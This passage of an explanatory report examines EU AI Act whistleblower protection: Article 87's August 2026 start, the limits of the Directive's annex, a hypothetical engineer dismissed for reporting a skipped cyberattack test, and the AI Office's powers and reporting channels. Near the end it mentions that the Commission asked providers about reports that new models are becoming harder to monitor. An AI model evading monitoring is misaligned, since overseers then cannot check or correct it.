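AIWI also argued that insiders wanted such a channel, citing its own 2025 survey of people at frontier AI companies. It quoted two anonymous respondents, one who wanted a channel where they could be certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate", and another who thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing more routine. AIWI gave no sample size or method with the quotations, so they illustrate demand but do not show how common it was. At launch, the tool could not fully give the first respondent that certainty, because the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report an AI Act breach had no legal protection against retaliation.

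Better evidence may come from a separate survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University in Britain. AIWI is asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know. Respondents stay anonymous and can skip any question, including which company they work for. To exclude impostors, AIWI controls recruitment, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for inconsistent responses. It plans to publish a report. Employees choose whether to take part, so those with strong views about whistleblowing may be overrepresented.

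## Legal protection and enforcement from August 2026

When the AI Office's tool opened in November 2025, its users had little legal protection and the AI Office could not yet fine the companies they reported. Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches, and the AI Office has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models and impose fines.

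### Article 87 and its start date

Whistleblower protection comes from Article 87 of the AI Act. Its single sentence, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the people who report them.

The protection started late because the AI Act set no separate date for Article 87, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applied. Some other parts of the Act applied earlier, including the bans on the most harmful uses of AI (February 2025) and the duties on providers of general-purpose models (August 2025). Those providers therefore had legal duties for a year before their employees had protection for reporting breaches of them.

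According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, five days before the tool opened. The package could have changed the date, but the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the general application date and did not amend Article 87. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

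The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whistleblower protection therefore applies before some of the duties whose breach people might want to report. For example, if someone discovers today that a recruitment system has no proper risk management, this usually isn't yet a breach of the duty that they could report.

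Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Staff would know whether managers had rejected a safeguard as too expensive.

Article 87 has the same weakness in national courts as the DMA's protection, and legislators did not even add the AI Act to the Directive's annex. If a national whistleblower law omits the AI Act, a dismissed employee can argue that Article 87 applies anyway because it is part of a regulation, which binds without national law. The employer can reply that the Directive's rules on proof and remedies exist only in national law. It is unclear who would win. Koivula and Koch expected some member states to lag behind.

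### The eight months before August

Pingen noted that confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who reported AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026. Given the Commission's warning about non-disclosure agreements, quoted by Creatives Unite, an employer that identified a whistleblower could cite the broken agreement as a reason for dismissal and perhaps sue for damages.

Some reports about AI already qualified for protection because they also concerned a law listed in the Directive's annex. For example, an engineer who reported that a company had trained a model on unlawfully obtained medical records could qualify because the annex covers data protection.

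AIWI went further and argued that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act. It reasoned that the Directive covers product safety and the AI Act is a product safety law. This argument has some support. Article 2(9) of the Act, in the copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, preserves the rules in "other" EU laws on consumer protection and product safety, which suggests that the Act is also a law of this kind. The AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that takes dangerous products off sale.

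The annex does not support AIWI's conclusion, however. Product safety is not an open category there. Under that heading, the annex to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lists only:

- the general product safety directive;
- a directive on the approval of motor vehicles;
- three laws on sensitive and dangerous products, namely defence-related products, weapons and chemicals that people can use to make explosives;
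- the product laws in two lists attached to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which deals with market surveillance.

The Directive could only cover breaches of the AI Act through those two lists. But the current version of the market surveillance regulation dates from 23 May 2024, three weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the AI Act's title does not name that regulation among the laws it amends. So the Directive already protected someone who reported that a talking toy broke the toy safety rules, which are on the list, but not someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act, at least not through those lists. Article 87 would also have been largely redundant if AIWI were right.

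The argument might still have helped a whistleblower in court, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a report falls within its scope. But the employer could have pointed out that the Commission had said the opposite in its guidance for the tool. AIWI itself did not suggest relying on the argument, and told insiders that until August they would depend solely on the AI Office's confidentiality.

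### The same dismissal in January and in September

Suppose the engineer who reported the skipped cyberattack check works in Milan. The company identifies the engineer as the source and dismisses them a few weeks later. EU rules let employees sue where they normally work, even if the employer is American, so in either month the case goes to an Italian court, regardless of where the AI Office is.

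If the engineer reported in January 2026, ordinary Italian employment law applies. An employee who claims that a dismissal was retaliation generally has to prove it, often without access to the managers' emails. The company can also rely on the non-disclosure agreement. To shift the burden of proof, the engineer would first have to persuade the court that the report concerned a law already in the annex. A skipped test of whether a model helps attackers does not clearly fall under any of the laws listed there.

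If the engineer reported in September 2026, they have to show that they made the report, had reasonable grounds for it and then lost their job. The company must prove that it had justified grounds for the dismissal. It cannot use the non-disclosure agreement if the engineer reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the company loses, remedies include reinstatement and full back pay, and some countries add damages, according to Koivula and Koch.

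An engineer who reported anonymously has to give up that anonymity to win a retaliation case, because they first have to prove that they sent the report. The passcode to the secure inbox and the AI Office's confirmation of receipt should help prove this, so it makes sense to keep both somewhere other than a work device.

The law is less clear when someone reports in January and is dismissed in September. Article 87 does not specify whether the date of the report or of the dismissal counts. Under the Directive, the test is what the whistleblower reasonably believed when reporting, which favours the company. But the ban on retaliation already applied when the dismissal took place. The Italian court could ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide. Anyone who reported before August and has not been identified might do well to send the report again.

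The Directive's protection will still have limits after August 2026. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. If the company had never released the new version, skipping the check might not have been a breach, and the engineer's protection would depend on having reasonably believed that it was.

### An employee in California

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But Koivula and Koch write that the companies' staff are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship, though they may live outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco would be covered under a French employment contract but not under a Californian one.

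That colleague can still use the tool. But if the company dismisses them in retaliation, they cannot use the Directive to make it justify the dismissal, or get their job back through a European court. The Directive also does not stop the company from suing them in California over a non-disclosure agreement.

Whether US securities law helps depends on what the company told its investors. If it said that it tests every model for cyberattack risks before release, an engineer who can show that managers skipped the test may have evidence of a misleading statement. If the company never told investors about testing, the same evidence shows a possible breach of the AI Act but probably not of securities law.

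Reporting only to the AI Office would not give the engineer this protection. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the main ban on retaliation under the SEC's whistleblower programme protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The engineer would therefore also have to report to the SEC before any retaliation. AIWI says that reporting to the AI Office does not forfeit SEC protection.

California's SB 53 is a poor substitute because it covers reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or within the company, but does not mention foreign regulators.

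AIWI suggests that someone in California might report to the AI Office because of its confidentiality, its expertise and trust in its ability to enforce the law. It also points out that people outside the United States received 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Office, unlike the SEC, doesn't offer whistleblowers money.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

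The AI Office could receive reports from November 2025, but until August 2026 it had no power to compel a model provider to answer questions about them. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act, it can now respond to the engineer's report in stages:

- **Request information.** It can ask the company for its test plans and results. Giving incorrect or misleading answers can itself lead to a fine, and an insider may be the only person able to tell officials that an answer is false.
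- **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are not enough, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and run the skipped cyberattack test itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Order measures.** It can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
- **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

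These articles do not let officials search a model provider's offices, which makes an insider's description of the relevant documents more valuable.

The AI Office has broader powers over AI systems, the finished products, under the Omnibus. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can order it to preserve data and fine it for each day that it refuses to cooperate. They need "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" to open a formal investigation, and they must then notify the company.

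The Omnibus also says that the accused company has no right to see confidential information in the file in these cases, which should help keep the company from learning a whistleblower's name. But the same provision lets the AI Office disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement", so confidentiality may be hard to maintain if a case depends on one insider's testimony.

### Which AI systems the Office supervises

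The Omnibus left the AI Office's exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models unchanged but expanded its responsibility for AI systems from 2 August. The Office is now responsible for a system even if a different provider made the underlying model, as long as both providers belong to the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the underlying model.

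National authorities still supervise some systems built on a provider's own model, including those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise most companies that only use an AI system. The AI Office supervises a company that uses a system only if that company also provides the system or belongs to the provider's group.

The expansion gives employees of the large platforms a choice between two whistleblower tools. For example, an employee might believe that an AI feature manipulates users in a way that the AI Act bans and also creates a systemic risk under the DSA. A report about the AI Act has firmer legal protection, because the DSA has no equivalent of Article 87. Using both tools also has a practical benefit, because the preamble to the Omnibus allows officials to use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if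 the company agrees. It is unclear whether that restriction covers unsolicited tips, but reporting through both tools avoids the risk that it does.

The AI Office may struggle to use all these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, but sets no minimum number of staff.

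### The complaint tool and the downstream channel

The AI Office has two other channels, and neither accepts anonymous submissions. One is a complaint tool that, according to the European Commission, is open to any person or organisation, with no professional link to the company required. The other, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), is for companies that build AI systems on another firm's model.

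| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Downstream-provider channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with a professional link to a company the AI Office supervises | Anyone | Companies that build on another firm's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models and the AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Only the AI systems | Only the duties on general-purpose models |
| Anonymous | Yes, if the person wishes | No | No |
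| Form | Online, with a secure inbox | Online, with contact details | Signed form sent by email |

An employee who uses the complaint tool by mistake reveals their name unnecessarily. Both complaint pages reduce this risk by directing insiders to the whistleblower tool.

A novelist who suspects that a provider left pirated books out of its training data summary can't use any of the three channels. The complaint tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, and the downstream channel is for companies that build on the model. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional link to the provider, so an insider would have to raise the issue there.

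### Use and results so far

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no published count of reports received through the whistleblower tool, and no case that the Commission had linked to such a report. The search did not cover the Commission's answers to questions from members of the European Parliament, which may include a count. On 24 August 2026, the Commission's page for the tool, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gave no figures and did not mention that protection against retaliation had begun three weeks earlier, a strange omission given that fear of retaliation is a main reason insiders stay silent.

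The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

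*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The August requests went to several providers and look like a general compliance check, and the November questions followed incidents that had already made headlines, so neither need have been prompted by a whistleblower. Insiders could still help judge the answers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and their supporters complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and an employee who helped write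 one may already know if it is false.
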